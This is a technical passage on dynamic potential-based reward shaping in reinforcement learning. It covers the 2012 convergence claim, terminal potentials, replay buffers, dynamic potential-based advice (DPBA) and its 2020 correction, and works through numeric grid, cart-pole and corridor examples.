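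Devlin and Kudenko call this the first published example of an agent that converges although its shaping reward is known not to. It is a clearer counterexample than the plan-based method to Laud's advice that the potential should converge before the agent does. They say only that the plan-based method's potential is not guaranteed to converge, whereas the potential here is certain not to, since it changes at every step until the last episode. The experiment cannot replace a convergence proof, because it covers a single small maze, uses a table of values, and sets γ to a value for which the infinite sums in the proof need not converge.

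### Several agents learning together

Both results extend to tasks in which several agents learn at once. The usual aim in these tasks is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, had already proved that shaping with a fixed potential leaves the equilibria unchanged, using an argument that Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov had applied to a single agent in 2008. If the policies of all the other agents stay fixed, shaping subtracts the same potential of the first state from the return of every policy open to the remaining agent, so its best reply does not change. The 2012 proof only adds the times to this argument. Any number of the agents can receive shaping, and each can have its own potential.

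An unchanged set of equilibria is a weaker guarantee than an unchanged optimal policy, because a task may have several equilibria of different quality. Shaping one agent changes what it tries, which changes what all the other agents experience. The group may then reach a different equilibrium, which could be better or worse than the one it would have reached without shaping. A difference in exploration that would have only a temporary effect on a single agent can therefore have a permanent effect on a group.

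The 2012 experiment with two agents shows this in a small coordination game. The first agent's opening move leads either to a safe payoff of 5 or to a risky branch, where both agents get 10 if they choose the same action and lose 10 if they do not. Playing safe and matching on the risky branch are both equilibria, but failing to match is not. Without shaping, fewer than a tenth of the pairs' final episodes followed the best policy. Pairs with random potentials that never converged found it more often, even when the potentials favoured failing to match, and they never settled on that failure. In the thesis, Devlin found the same improvement with a fixed potential that favoured failing to match. He explained that the potential led the agents to try the risky branch more often, which gave them more chances to discover that matching gives the higher reward. This result depends on the potential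 form. When the same researchers gave agents a plain bonus for failing to match in their 2011 version of the game, they learned not to match.

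## What the 2012 proof requires and what it leaves open

The 2012 proof shows that shaping subtracts the same amount, Φ(s₀, t₀), from the return of every path that starts in state s₀ at time t₀. This requires all other potential terms in the sum of the shaping rewards to cancel. A remainder can come from the potential at the end of the path, or from a difference between the potential added when the agent enters a state and the one subtracted when it leaves. Even without a remainder, the proof is about true returns, while a learning agent relies on estimates that it may have learned under different potentials.

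### The potential at the end of an episode

After n moves, the shaping rewards add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ, tₙ) − Φ(s₀, t₀). Devlin and Kudenko sum over infinitely many moves and state no condition under which the first term disappears. Bahrpeyma's restatement of their theorem requires γ to be below 1 and the potentials to stay within fixed bounds if the task never ends. In an episodic task, it requires that the first term at the end of the episode not depend on the agent's actions, which is usually ensured by setting the terminal potential to zero. Bahrpeyma credits Grześ with showing in 2017 that a shaped learner converges to a different solution if the potential breaks this rule.

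The corridor, with its reward of 10 for entering G, shows how this can happen. If the agent enters G on move n, the task reward contributes 10γⁿ⁻¹ and the remainder contributes γⁿΦ(G). Their sum is γⁿ⁻¹(10 + 0.9Φ(G)), so a nonzero potential for G has the same effect as a different goal reward. With Φ(G) = −12, reaching the goal is worth 10 − 10.8 = −0.8, and the agent does best by never arriving. Φ(G) is fixed whatever the agent did last, but it still does harm because the agent's actions determine n. A fixed nonzero terminal potential is safe only if the agent cannot change the episode's length.

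A positive terminal potential can also mislead the agent if the episode can end in more than one way. Suppose room B has a side door to a cupboard X, where the episode ends without reward. If Φ(X) = 12 and Φ(G) = 0, the door is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 and going forward is worth 9. Subtracting the potential of B from both doesn't change their order, so the agent leaves by the door. A designer is unlikely to write such a potential by hand, but a neural network that learns potentials can output a nonzero value for a final state. Bahrpeyma therefore advises programmers to set the terminal potential to zero explicitly.

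Devlin and Kudenko do not say whether the goal cell in their maze experiment had a potential of zero. Whether it did probably made no difference. With γ = 1, the remainder is the potential of the goal. The uniform scheme would draw that potential regardless of the route, and the biased scheme would set it to zero, because the goal is at distance zero from itself.

In a task that never ends, a potential that grows too fast can make wandering forever score better than reaching the goal. If every room except G starts with a potential of 10 and these potentials grow by a ninth on every move, the discount exactly offsets the growth, and the shaping reward for moving between A and B is always zero. An agent that shuttles between A and B forever then gets a shaped return of 0, while one that walks straight to G gets 8.1 − 10 = −1.9. Bounded potentials prevent this. Any growth slower than a ninth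 per move would also prevent it here, because the last term of the sum would still vanish, but bounded potentials also keep the rewards bounded, which the convergence conditions for Q-learning require.

### Matching the gain and the loss

The proof also requires the agent, on leaving a state, to subtract the potential that state had when the agent entered it. Code written for a fixed potential can easily break this requirement. It can compute γΦ(s') − Φ(s) after each move by looking up both states, but if the potential changes during training, both lookups return the newest values, so the code may subtract a different potential from the one s had on entry.

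Write Φⱼ for the potentials at time j. The shaping reward for move j, from sⱼ to sⱼ₊₁, is then

γΦⱼ₊₁(sⱼ₊₁) − Φⱼ₊₁(sⱼ).

On entering sⱼ, the agent gained Φⱼ(sⱼ), and on leaving it loses Φⱼ₊₁(sⱼ), in both cases with the weight γʲ. The difference stays in the sum, which becomes

−Φ₀(s₀) − Σ γʲ[Φⱼ₊₁(sⱼ) − Φⱼ(sⱼ)],

provided that the last term vanishes. Each bracket is the amount by which the potential of a room rose while the agent was in it. The agent pays for every rise and keeps every fall.

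The agent can exploit drops in potential. Suppose potentials measure how long a room has gone unvisited, so that A, B and C each have a potential of 7 when the agent enters (or starts there), drop to 5 while it is inside, and recover once it has left. If the agent uses the newest value for both potentials, every move between these rooms earns 0.9 × 7 − 5 = 1.3. Shuttling between A and B forever then earns a discounted total of 13, more than the 1.3 + 1.17 − 4.05 + 8.1 = 6.52 from the straight walk. If the agent instead subtracts the 7 it recorded on arrival, shuttling earns −7 and the straight walk earns 1.1.

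Small errors of this kind may be harmless. If no potential changes by more than δ during a stay, the remainder lies between −δ/(1 − γ) and δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the difference in return between two paths can therefore shift by at most 20δ. The best path in the corridor has a return of 8.1 and the next best has 6.56, so the straight walk still has the highest return for any δ below about 0.077. The rule matters most for potentials that change quickly and for tasks where good and bad behaviour have similar returns.

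The same problem arises when a designer fades shaping out with a weight w that shrinks during training. Multiplying the finished shaping reward by the weight, as in wₖ[γΦ(s') − Φ(s)], does not preserve the guarantee if the weight changes within an episode. Bahrpeyma's remedy is to make the weight part of the potential:

γwₖ₊₁Φ(s') − wₖΦ(s).

For example, let the potentials of A, B and C be 2, 5 and 8, and let the weights on the three moves to G be 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Multiplying each finished shaping reward by its weight gives 2.5, 1.1 and −2. Their discounted sum is 1.87, but the proof requires −2. A weight that changes only between episodes doesn't cause this mismatch.

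### What the potential may depend on

The cancellation works for any numbers, but Bahrpeyma argues that where they come from affects what the guarantee means, because the claim that shaping preserves the optimal policy requires a well-defined task in which that policy is optimal.

If the potential depends only on the clock, the task is easy to define by making each state a room and a time. The shaping reward is then an ordinary reward for moving between these states. The same approach works if the potential depends on a summary of past experience, such as visit counts, that is enough to predict its own next value. If Φ(B) is 5 on the first visit and 2.5 on the second, "B on the first visit" and "B on the second visit" are different states with fixed potentials. Potentials that depend on the entire history need a separate theory, published in 2025.

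Bahrpeyma is more cautious about potentials that depend on parts of the learner, such as its value estimates, its stored experience or its current policy. A state would then have to include everything inside the learner. The resulting task is enormous, it differs from one learner to the next, and nobody has shown that the standard theory applies to it. He concludes that such a potential does not inherit policy invariance in the original task and that researchers should not claim that it does.

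This seems stricter than the calculation with returns requires, because the gains and losses cancel whether the potentials come from a clock or a neural network. His caution is better justified for learning. The usual proofs that Q-learning converges assume that the reward for a move always follows the same distribution, and that assumption fails if the reward comes from the agent's own changing estimates.

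Bahrpeyma also distinguishes between revising a potential and evaluating a fixed one on a changing input. If the potential is the number of subgoals completed so far, its value changes as the agent works, but the rule for computing it stays the same. He counts this as a static potential on a larger state, and the 1999 theorem covers it. He calls a potential dynamic only if new information changes the rule after training has begun, as when a network that outputs potentials is updated.

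Bahrpeyma classifies the plan-based shaping of Grześ and Kudenko as static because its potential is the agent's position in a fixed plan. This holds for states in the plan, but the stored potentials for states outside it can rise during training, which looks like a revision. Visit counts are also ambiguous. He lists them as a possible part of the state but elsewhere treats the counts behind novelty bonuses as parameters that training revises.

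The choice of label matters less to a learning agent than whether its table has a separate entry for each version of the state. If the potential depends on the visit count but the table has one row per room, the agent must fit values for several different states into the same row, whichever label is used.

### Stored experience

Many agents keep past moves in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly in random batches. Each stored move has a shaping reward that the agent calculated with the potentials at the time. If the potentials have changed since, the programmer has to decide what to do with the old rewards.

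Suppose the agent stored its moves when the potentials of A, B and C were 2, 5 and 8, and the potentials have since risen to 4, 9 and 12. The program can leave the stored rewards unchanged, recalculate only the arrival terms, or recalculate both terms.

| Treatment of stored moves | A to B | B to C | C to G | Shaped return, straight walk | Shaped return, shuttling between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
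| Leave as stored | 2.5 | 2.2 | −8 | 6.1 | −2 |
| Recalculate arrival only | 6.1 | 5.8 | −8 | 12.9 | 25.5 |
| Recalculate both terms | 4.1 | 1.8 | −12 | 4.1 | −4 |

Recalculating only the arrival term stops the potentials from cancelling in the sum. The agent gains the new potential on entering a room and loses the old one on leaving, so it earns the difference on every visit, and moving back and forth between rooms becomes the best behaviour. Bahrpeyma points out that no version of the 2012 proof covers this case.

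Recalculating both terms under the current potentials is sound for a different reason. The buffer then holds experience of a task with one fixed potential, so the 1999 theorem applies. Each change in the potentials creates another such task with the same optimal policies, but the agent's estimates have to adjust.

Leaving the stored rewards unchanged preserves the sum along the original path, but the agent replays single moves and completes each one with its current estimate of what follows. Suppose its estimates in A and C already match the new potentials, so they are 8.1 − 4 = 4.1 and 10 − 12 = −2. The stored move from B to C then gives a value of 2.2 + 0.9 × (−2) = 0.4 for going forward. A stored move from B to A, with the old shaping reward of −3.2, gives −3.2 + 0.9 × 4.1 = 0.49 for going back. The wrong action looks better, although every stored reward was correct when it was stored.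 Recalculating both shaping rewards with the new potentials gives values of 0 and −1.71, which are in the right order.

In this example, recalculating both terms is the better choice. Bahrpeyma describes a trade-off and does not recommend a single option. He separates three properties that people tend to confuse when discussing replay: whether the gains and losses match, whether the buffer preserves the reward the agent received, and whether the learning target stays fixed. Matching gains and losses does not keep the target fixed. He suggests either changing the potentials only at intervals and emptying the buffer each time, which wastes data, or limiting how fast the potentials change. He found no controlled study comparing these options.

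Agents that learn only from new experience avoid the buffer problem, but their learning target still changes. Methods that sum several rewards before using a value estimate need a matching pair of potentials for each step in the sum.

### Does the potential have to settle?

Even without a replay buffer, a Q-table mixes old and new potentials, because each entry reflects the potentials in effect when the agent tried that action. The agent tries some actions more often than others, so their entries can reflect different potentials.

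Without shaping, the values in B are 9 for going forward and 7.29 for going back. For simplicity, suppose each update replaces the old entry completely and the estimates for the neighbouring rooms are exact.

| Potential of B | Action the agent has just tried | Entry for forward | Entry for back | Better-looking action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Both, on separate visits | 4 | 2.29 | Forward |
| 7 | Forward | 2 | 2.29 | Back |
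| 4 | Back | 2 | 3.29 | Back |

Going forward is better by 1.71 throughout. When the potential rises to 7, only the entry for going forward drops, so the neglected action, going back, looks better. Normally the agent would then try going back, update that entry to 0.29, and so correct the error. But the potential falls to 4 first, so the update raises the entry for going back to 3.29, while the entry for going forward still reflects the potential of 7. The agent will now go forward only if it explores at random. One such try would set the entry for going forward to 5 and make it the higher of the two again, but exploration usually fades during training.

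With a normal learning rate α, a steady drift in the potential is enough to cause such errors. If the potential rises by d on every visit and the agent tries an action on a share p of visits, the entry for that action lags by about d/(αp) on average. If α = 0.1 and the agent goes forward on 95% of its visits to B and back on 5%, the entry for going back lags by about 200d and the entry for going forward by about 10.5d. The order reverses once the difference exceeds 1.71, which happens if the potential rises by more than about 0.009 per visit. This is a rough calculation for one room, but it suggests that how fast a potential can safely change depends on how often the agent tries its least favoured action.

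The usual convergence conditions do not solve the problem, because they require the learning rate to fall towards zero. As it falls, each entry averages over a longer stretch of the past and lags further behind a potential that keeps drifting.

Devlin and Kudenko tested their claim with random potentials that changed at every step but were drawn from fixed distributions. Each cell of the maze therefore had the same average potential throughout the experiment. A Q-table entry that averages over many visits is lowered by about that average, whichever action it belongs to and whenever the agent tried it. In effect, the agent had a fixed potential with a lot of noise, as did the agents in the two-agent game. These experiments show that an agent can cope with a noisy potential that never settles, but they did not test a potential whose average keeps changing.

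A direct contradiction of the 2012 claim comes from Chen, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *A Variance Minimization Approach to Temporal-Difference Learning*. They write that the result requires the potential to converge, and that otherwise the Q-values are not guaranteed to. They give no proof, and their interest in the question comes from their own algorithm. It keeps a running average ω of the errors in the agent's value estimates and subtracts this average from each error before learning from it. To show that this leaves the best policy unchanged, they treat ω as a shaping reward. A potential of ω/(γ − 1) in every state gives

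γω/(γ − 1) − ω/(γ − 1) = ω.

They prove that ω converges and conclude that their algorithm preserves the optimal policy. But both terms in this formula use the same value of ω, so the gain on entering a state and the loss on leaving it match only once ω has stopped changing. Their argument therefore needs convergence, but for a reason that does not apply to the paired potentials of 2012. Every algorithm reached the optimal policy in their tabular maze and cliff-walking experiments, but because ω converges, these results cannot show what happens when a potential does not converge.

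Chen and colleagues are right that a table of Q-values cannot converge to the true shaped values while the potential keeps changing, because those values include the potential and change with it. Devlin and Kudenko are also right that the true order of the actions stays the same at every moment. But neither group proved that a learner with an ordinary table will find that order while the potential keeps changing, and the example in room B shows how it can fail.

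Whenever the agent enters a room and finds that the room's potential has risen by 2, it could repair the table by subtracting 2 from the entries for all the actions there. The entries would then all contain the same potential, and drift could not reverse their order. But later changes in potential would no longer influence what the agent does. If one adds the current potential back to every entry, the shaping terms drop out of the Q-learning update, leaving the update of an agent without shaping whose table started with the first potentials. With a Q-table, a changing potential steers exploration only through out-of-date entries, which can also put the actions in the wrong order.

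## 2015: turning any reward into a changing potential

The 2012 proof allows a potential to change for any reason, but someone still has to choose its values. A person who knows a task can often say which actions deserve encouragement, such as pushing a cart to the left when the pole on it leans left, without knowing what potential each situation should have. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) let the expert write down the extra rewards directly, and the agent learns potentials that reproduce them. The method, now usually called dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), relies on the 2012 proof, which Devlin co-wrote.

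### Why advice makes a poor potential

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had already extended potentials from states to pairs of a state and an action. An expert who favours action a in state s might therefore set Φ(s, a) = 1 and leave every other potential at 0. Harutyunyan and colleagues show what happens next, ignoring the discount for simplicity. If the agent takes the favoured action and then does anything else, the shaping reward is

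F = Φ(s', a') − Φ(s, a) = 0 − 1 = −1.

The expert wanted to reward the action, but the agent loses 1 for taking it and has to add the potential back when choosing actions. She could fix this by also giving potentials to the states and actions that follow, but she would have to know where each action leads.

Advice that covers many states has a similar problem. If the agent takes two favoured actions in a row, both with a potential of 1, the shaping reward for the first is γ − 1, which is −0.01 when γ = 0.99. Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) point out in *Policy Transfer using Reward Shaping* that an agent following the advice perfectly would then receive almost no shaping reward. They tried such potentials and report that these did worse than DPBA, but they leave out the results.

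### A second value function

Write R† for the reward the expert would like to give. The DPBA agent has two tables and updates both with Sarsa. The first holds the ordinary Q-values. The second, Φ(s, a), also estimates a discounted sum of future rewards, but those rewards are the expert's with the sign reversed. Each move has four steps:

1. The agent takes action a in state s, arrives in s' and chooses its next action a' with the help of Q.
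2. It updates the second table: Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β[−R†(s, a) + γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a)].
3. It computes the shaping reward F = γΦₜ₊₁(s', a') − Φₜ(s, a).
4. It updates Q(s, a) with the task reward plus F.

The subscripts in step 3 mean that the agent subtracts the value Φ(s, a) had before step 2, which is the value it added one move earlier. The gain on arrival therefore matches the loss on departure, as the 2012 proof requires.

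Suppose the expert gives a reward of 1 for every step forward in the corridor of rooms A, B, C and G. Both tables start at zero, γ is 0.9, β is 0.5, and the agent walks straight to G each time.

| Walk | Shaping reward, A to B | B to C | C to G |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| After Φ has settled | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent gets no shaping reward on its first walk, because every potential is still zero when the agent uses it. On later walks, the shaping rewards approach the expert's reward of 1, starting from the end of the corridor. Harutyunyan and colleagues expect simple advice to take effect sooner, since the agent has less to learn about the potentials.

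### Why the shaping reward equals the advice

Suppose for now that the agent's policy stays fixed and that Φ has converged to the true values for that policy. Each value then equals the immediate reward plus the discounted average of the next value:

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γE[Φ(s', a')],

where E stands for the average over the possible next states and the agent's possible next actions. Moving the terms around gives

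γE[Φ(s', a')] − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a).

The left side is the average shaping reward for taking action a in s, so on average the agent receives the reward the expert specified. The sign is reversed because the shaping reward subtracts Φ(s, a), so a negative potential becomes a positive reward.

The equality holds for the average, and a single move can bring more or less:

F = R†(s, a) + γ(Φ(s', a') − E[Φ(s', a')]).

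Harutyunyan and colleagues describe the second term as extra encouragement for moves that turn out better than expected, but Φ counts the expert's rewards as negative, so a higher Φ means that less advice reward lies ahead. For an agent that always walks forward in the corridor, the settled values for going forward are −2.71 in A, −1.9 in B and −1 in C, and the value for going back from B is −2.44. If the agent enters B and then, unusually, goes back, its shaping reward for the move into B is 0.9 × (−2.44) + 2.71, or about 0.51, compared with the expert's reward of 1. The difference of 0.49 is the discounted value of the additional advice reward that the detour would otherwise bring, and subtracting it keeps the method from rewarding the agent for going in circles.

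Brys and colleagues stress that the agent must learn Φ on-policy, as Sarsa does, so that its values reflect the actions the agent actually takes. If the update used the best next value, as in Q-learning, Φ would overestimate the value of what follows whenever the agent chose another action, and the average shaping reward would be lower than the advice.

### Two learning speeds

In practice the policy changes as the agent learns Q, and each change alters the values that Φ should have. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore require Φ to be learned much faster than Q. If α is the learning rate for Q and β is the learning rate for Φ, the ratio α/β must approach zero as training continues.

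This arrangement is called two-timescale stochastic approximation. As Borkar (2024) explains in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, the slow learner changes so gradually that the fast one can settle as if the policy were fixed. The slow learner can then learn as if the fast one had already settled. Here, Q would be learning from shaping rewards that already match the advice.

Harutyunyan and colleagues say that convergence follows from known theorems and, for clarity, omit the analysis. Those theorems also place conditions on each learning rate separately. According to Borkar, the rates over all updates must add up to infinity so that the learner can correct any error, and their squares must have a finite sum so that the noise dies out. Rates of 1/t for Q and 1/t^(2/3) for Φ would meet all the conditions. The 2015 experiments used a constant β and an α that starts at 0.05 and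 is multiplied by 0.999 at each update of the rate. The ratio of α to β does approach zero, but the values of α add up to only 50 and the sum of the squares of β grows without limit. The convergence argument therefore doesn't cover the experiments, though this may matter little in runs of 100 episodes.

Harutyunyan and colleagues say that Φ must converge for the shaping reward to match the advice, but not for the optimal policy to stay the same.

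### The claim about the optimal policy

To support this, they repeat the 2012 calculation with potentials that also depend on the action, and get

Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ₀(s, a).

Here Φ₀ is the table of potentials before training. They conclude that an agent that has learned the optimal Q-values for the shaped task can recover the original optimal policy by adding Φ₀ back when it chooses actions. If that table starts at zero, the agent can choose the action with the largest shaped Q-value. This would make advice about actions as easy to use as a potential over states. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, later showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) that the claim is wrong.

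### The grid

The first 2015 experiment is a small version of the bicycle problem. An agent starts in the top left corner of a 20-by-20 grid and has to reach the bottom right corner, the only place with a task reward. It can move in four directions, and an episode ends at the goal or after 10,000 steps. The advice is a reward of 1 for every move right or down.

Harutyunyan and colleagues compared three Sarsa agents over 50 runs of 100 episodes each. One received no advice, one received the advice as plain extra reward, and one used DPBA. All three took a random action 10% of the time and used γ = 0.99. The DPBA agent also used β = 0.1.

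The agent that received the advice as plain extra reward got worse as training went on, because it learned to collect that reward repeatedly. If the reward for reaching the goal is 1, as in Behboudian and colleagues' replication, the shortest route, which takes 38 moves, has a return of about 32, including the advice reward. Moving right and left forever has a return of about 50. The DPBA agent received the same advice and learned the route much faster than the agent without advice.

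They left one obvious alternative out of this comparison, a fixed potential equal to the agent's column plus its row. They acknowledge that it performs better at the beginning because the agent doesn't have to learn it. They omitted it because it relies on knowledge about places, and the experiment compares two ways of using advice about actions.

### Cart-pole

The second task is to balance a pole on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right with a small force. The agent receives a penalty when the pole drops and nothing otherwise. The episode ends if the pole tilts by more than 45 degrees or stays up for 10,000 steps, so longer episodes are better. The advice is a reward of 0.1 for pushing the cart in the direction the pole leans.

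Harutyunyan and colleagues compared DPBA with four alternatives: Sarsa(λ) without shaping, the advice added as plain extra reward, the advice used directly as a potential, and a fixed potential that falls with the square of the pole's angle. They again ran each method 50 times for 100 episodes. They tuned the discount factor separately for each method and also compared all of them at 0.8, the best value for the agent without shaping. The table gives the average number of steps per episode, over the last ten episodes and over all 100.

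| Method | Tuned γ | Last ten, tuned γ | All episodes, tuned γ | Last ten, γ = 0.8 | All episodes, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 0.8 | 5,115 | 3,122 | 5,115 | 3,122 |
| Advice as plain reward | 0.99 | 9,511 | 6,821 | 6,357 | 3,405 |
| Advice as potential | 0.99 | 8,618 | 3,963 | 80 | 66 |
| Angle potential | 0.99 | 9,860 | 8,292 | 3,745 | 2,118 |
| DPBA | 0.4 | 9,982 | 9,181 | 8,662 | 5,228 |

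DPBA did best in every column. With its tuned discount, it balanced the pole reliably after about 30 episodes. When both methods had their best discount, its lead over the angle potential was much smaller, about 11% over all episodes and 1% at the end. But the angle potential needs an exact measurement of the pole's angle, while an onlooker can judge roughly which way the pole leans.

Adding the advice as plain reward worked well in cart-pole, although it had trapped the agent in the grid. An agent that repeats the same movements to collect this reward keeps the episode going, which is the aim of the task. The added reward can still change the optimal policy, because an agent that holds the pole perfectly upright never earns the reward for correcting a lean. Using the advice directly as a potential failed completely at γ = 0.8. This may be partly because each favoured action followed by another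 reduces the agent's reward by 0.02 at that discount, twenty times as much as at 0.99.

A discount factor of 0.4 is unusually low. A penalty five moves away counts for about 1% of its size, so the agent hardly takes a later fall into account. Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that this suits DPBA because heavier discounting lets Φ settle sooner, and an agent with informative rewards at every step has less need to look ahead. But different discount factors define different tasks, and policy invariance applies to a shaped and an unshaped task with the same γ. The tuned columns therefore mix the effect of the advice with the effect of the discount. The columns for γ = 0.8 separate the two effects, although that value suits the unshaped agent best.

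Behboudian and colleagues' replication suggests that DPBA's advantage doesn't depend on heavy discounting. In the grid, they used the 2015 settings and 50 runs. For cart-pole, they used a different version of the task, with no discounting (γ = 1), at most 200 steps per episode and a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays up, and averaged 30 runs. The DPBA agent learned faster than plain Sarsa in both tasks. All of these experiments used helpful advice, so they didn't test whether an agent recovers from bad advice.

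### Advice from an old policy and from people

Brys and colleagues used DPBA to carry over what an agent had learned in an easier task. Their advice reward for an action was the probability that the old policy would take it. In one experiment, the old policy came from the ordinary Mountain Car task and the new task was a version with a three-dimensional landscape. Over 100 trials, the agent learned faster than one without the old policy, even when the old policy came from only 25 episodes of training and was far from optimal. In that case, another method, which at first makes the agent carry out the old policy's actions, did worse than learning from scratch.

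The advice can also come from a person watching the agent. In Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues' *Shaping Mario with Human Advice* (2015), participants watched an agent play a version of Super Mario Bros. for five episodes and pressed a key whenever they thought it did something good. The agent then played another 95 episodes without advice. Participants pressed the key about 45 times per run on average, while the learner had 84,864 features. Over the first five episodes, the average score was −376 without advice, 401 with advice from people who didn't know how the agent represented the game, and 402 with advice from people who did. Over all 100 episodes, the scores were 470, 677 and 774 respectively, each averaged over 21 runs. The difference between the two groups of advisers was not significant.

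The derivation assumes a fixed R†, but a person giving advice by key press may reward an action once and not the next time. Harutyunyan and colleagues left such inconsistent advice to later work, noting that it makes the convergence of Φ harder to analyse.

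## 2020: the flaw in that method and two repairs

According to the 2015 claim, a DPBA agent whose potentials start at zero can act on its shaped Q-values alone. In 2020 Behboudian and colleagues showed that such an agent can settle on a wrong policy.

They want a shaping method to accept any reward function as advice, leave the optimal policy unchanged, and speed up learning when the advice is good. DPBA meets the first and third requirements but can change the optimal policy. Their first repair restores the optimal policy but no longer speeds up learning. Their second, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), meets all three requirements in their experiments, though its guarantee is weaker than it sounds.

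### An offset that changes with the potentials

The 2015 calculation starts at the first move of training, which is why the potential left over is Φ₀(s, a). That is correct for the first move, but the agent also has to choose actions later. If it is in state s at time t, the rewards still to come start at time t, and the potential left over is the current one:

Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a).

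The 2012 proof also subtracts the potential at time t. This is harmless there because the potential depends only on the state, so it is the same for every action. DPBA gives each action its own potential, so the subtraction can change which action looks best. Starting the potentials at zero removes only Φ₀, and Φₜ is no longer zero once the agent has learned anything about the advice.

Behboudian and colleagues demonstrate the error in a two-by-two grid. The agent crosses cells 1, 2 and 3, in that order, on its way to the goal G. Reaching G gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.3. The advice is deliberately bad and gives a reward of 1 for moving away from the goal.

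Suppose the potentials have converged for an agent that walks straight to G. In cell 3, finishing is worth 1. Stepping back to cell 2 and then walking to G is worth 0.3² = 0.09, because the agent collects the same reward two moves later. The advice gives a reward of 1 for stepping back and nothing for the moves after it, so the potential of stepping back is −1.

| In cell 3 | Finish | Step back |
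|---|---|---|
| Q-value in the original task | 1 | 0.09 |
| Current potential Φₜ | 0 | −1 |
| Shaped Q-value | 1 | 1.09 |
| Shaped Q-value plus Φ₀ (the 2015 rule) | 1 | 1.09 |
| Shaped Q-value plus Φₜ | 1 | 0.09 |

The 2015 rule chooses to step back. Adding the current potential restores the right order.

The mistake doesn't correct itself once the agent acts on it. An agent that steps back and returns forever collects advice worth 1 + 0.3² + 0.3⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.09) ≈ 1.099, which is still more than the 1 for finishing. If the move from cell 2 to cell 1 also earns advice, the agent does better by moving back and forth between those two cells, which makes stepping back from cell 3 worth about 1.33. These margins are small because the discount is heavy. With γ = 0.99, stepping back and returning forever would be worth about 50.

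The agent goes wrong even though the shaping rewards along every path from the start still cancel. Suppose it goes from cell 1 to cell 3, steps back once and then finishes, with the potentials in the table and zero for all other actions. It loses 0.3 on the move from cell 2 to cell 3, because the arrival potential there is that of the action it takes next, and then receives 1 for stepping back. After discounting, these amounts are −0.09 and 0.09. A Q-table credits the loss to the move into cell 3, so when the agent compares its options there, it counts the gain from stepping back but not the loss.

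### What the 2015 paper had already shown

The error also follows from the other main result of Harutyunyan and colleagues, that once the potentials settle, the average shaping reward F equals the expert's reward R†. An agent learning from R + F then learns, on average, from R + R†. If it acts greedily on what it learns, it solves the task with the advice added as plain reward, and that task can have a different optimal policy from the original.

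The corrected formula leads to the same result, because subtracting a settled potential from Q adds the long-run value of the advice to the value of the task. In the corridor, advice of 4 for every forward step would again keep the agent shuttling between A and B. No method can both deliver the expert's rewards faithfully and guarantee that a greedy agent will ignore them when they conflict with the task.

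By this reasoning, a DPBA agent with settled values would also prefer to loop in the 20-by-20 grid of 2015, yet DPBA found the goal there, while the same advice given as plain reward trapped the agent in a loop. In the cell next to the goal, finishing would be worth 2 (the goal and the last piece of advice), and stepping back first would be worth 0.99 + 0.98 × 2, or about 2.95. But the experiment lasted only 100 episodes, and with ε = 0.1 and four directions, an agent on the right route tries any particular wrong move on only 2.5% of its visits, so its estimates for those moves had probably not converged. If so, DPBA did well partly because the runs ended too early for it to learn to loop. Even sensible advice can cause this problem, since rewarding moves to the right and down makes looping optimal.

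### Bad advice in the small grid

Behboudian and colleagues trained a Sarsa agent without advice, a DPBA agent and a corrected DPBA agent, which adds the current potential when it chooses an action. They averaged results over 50 runs, capped episodes at 100 steps and chose learning rates separately for each agent. The probability of a random action started at 0.1 and fell to zero.

With the bad advice, DPBA did not converge to the three-move route. The agent might have stopped exploring too soon, so the experiment was repeated with starting exploration probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5. DPBA failed both times. The corrected agent found the route.

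Meeting the learning-rate condition in the 2015 convergence argument would not fix DPBA. The argument requires the ratio of Φ's learning rate to Q's to keep growing, and the best values for DPBA, 0.5 for Φ and 0.2 for Q, were far from that. But a growing ratio would only make the shaping rewards match the advice more closely, and the advice is what leads the agent away from the goal.

They tried bad advice only on this tiny grid, but a failure there is enough to refute a guarantee of policy invariance, which has to hold in every task.

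### Why the corrected version learns slowly

Behboudian and colleagues then reversed the advice, so that it gave a reward of 1 for each move towards the goal. They expected the corrected agent to learn faster than plain Sarsa, but it learned more slowly, although it eventually found the route.

They attribute this to the agent using two different versions of the potential. The Q-table contains shaping rewards based on older potentials, while the correction uses the newest one. Good advice pushes the potentials of advised actions down from zero, so the newest potential is usually lower than the older ones. The correction adds this lower value, which takes away more than shaping has put in.

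A single update shows the size of the effect. This example uses the learning rates that worked best for the corrected agent with good advice, α = 0.2 for Q and β = 0.1 for Φ. It assumes that the task reward has not yet reached this part of the table and that the next action still has a potential of zero. When the agent takes an advised action for the first time, all the potentials it uses are zero, so the shaping reward is 0 and Q stays at 0. The action's potential falls to −0.1. The agent now scores this action at 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 and untried actions at 0, so it avoids the action the expert has just praised.

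If it takes the action again by chance, the shaping reward is 0.1, Q rises to 0.02 and the potential falls to −0.19, for a score of −0.17. The score keeps falling until the sixth visit, when it is about −0.27, and then starts to recover. The correct first move in the small grid has a true value of 0.09, so a handicap of this size can easily hide it.

*Policy invariant explicit shaping* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of the work, confirms in simulation that the potentials kept falling for dozens of episodes.

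| Advised move | Episode 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From cell 1 | −0.09 | −0.37 | −0.56 | −0.79 | −0.92 | −0.97 |
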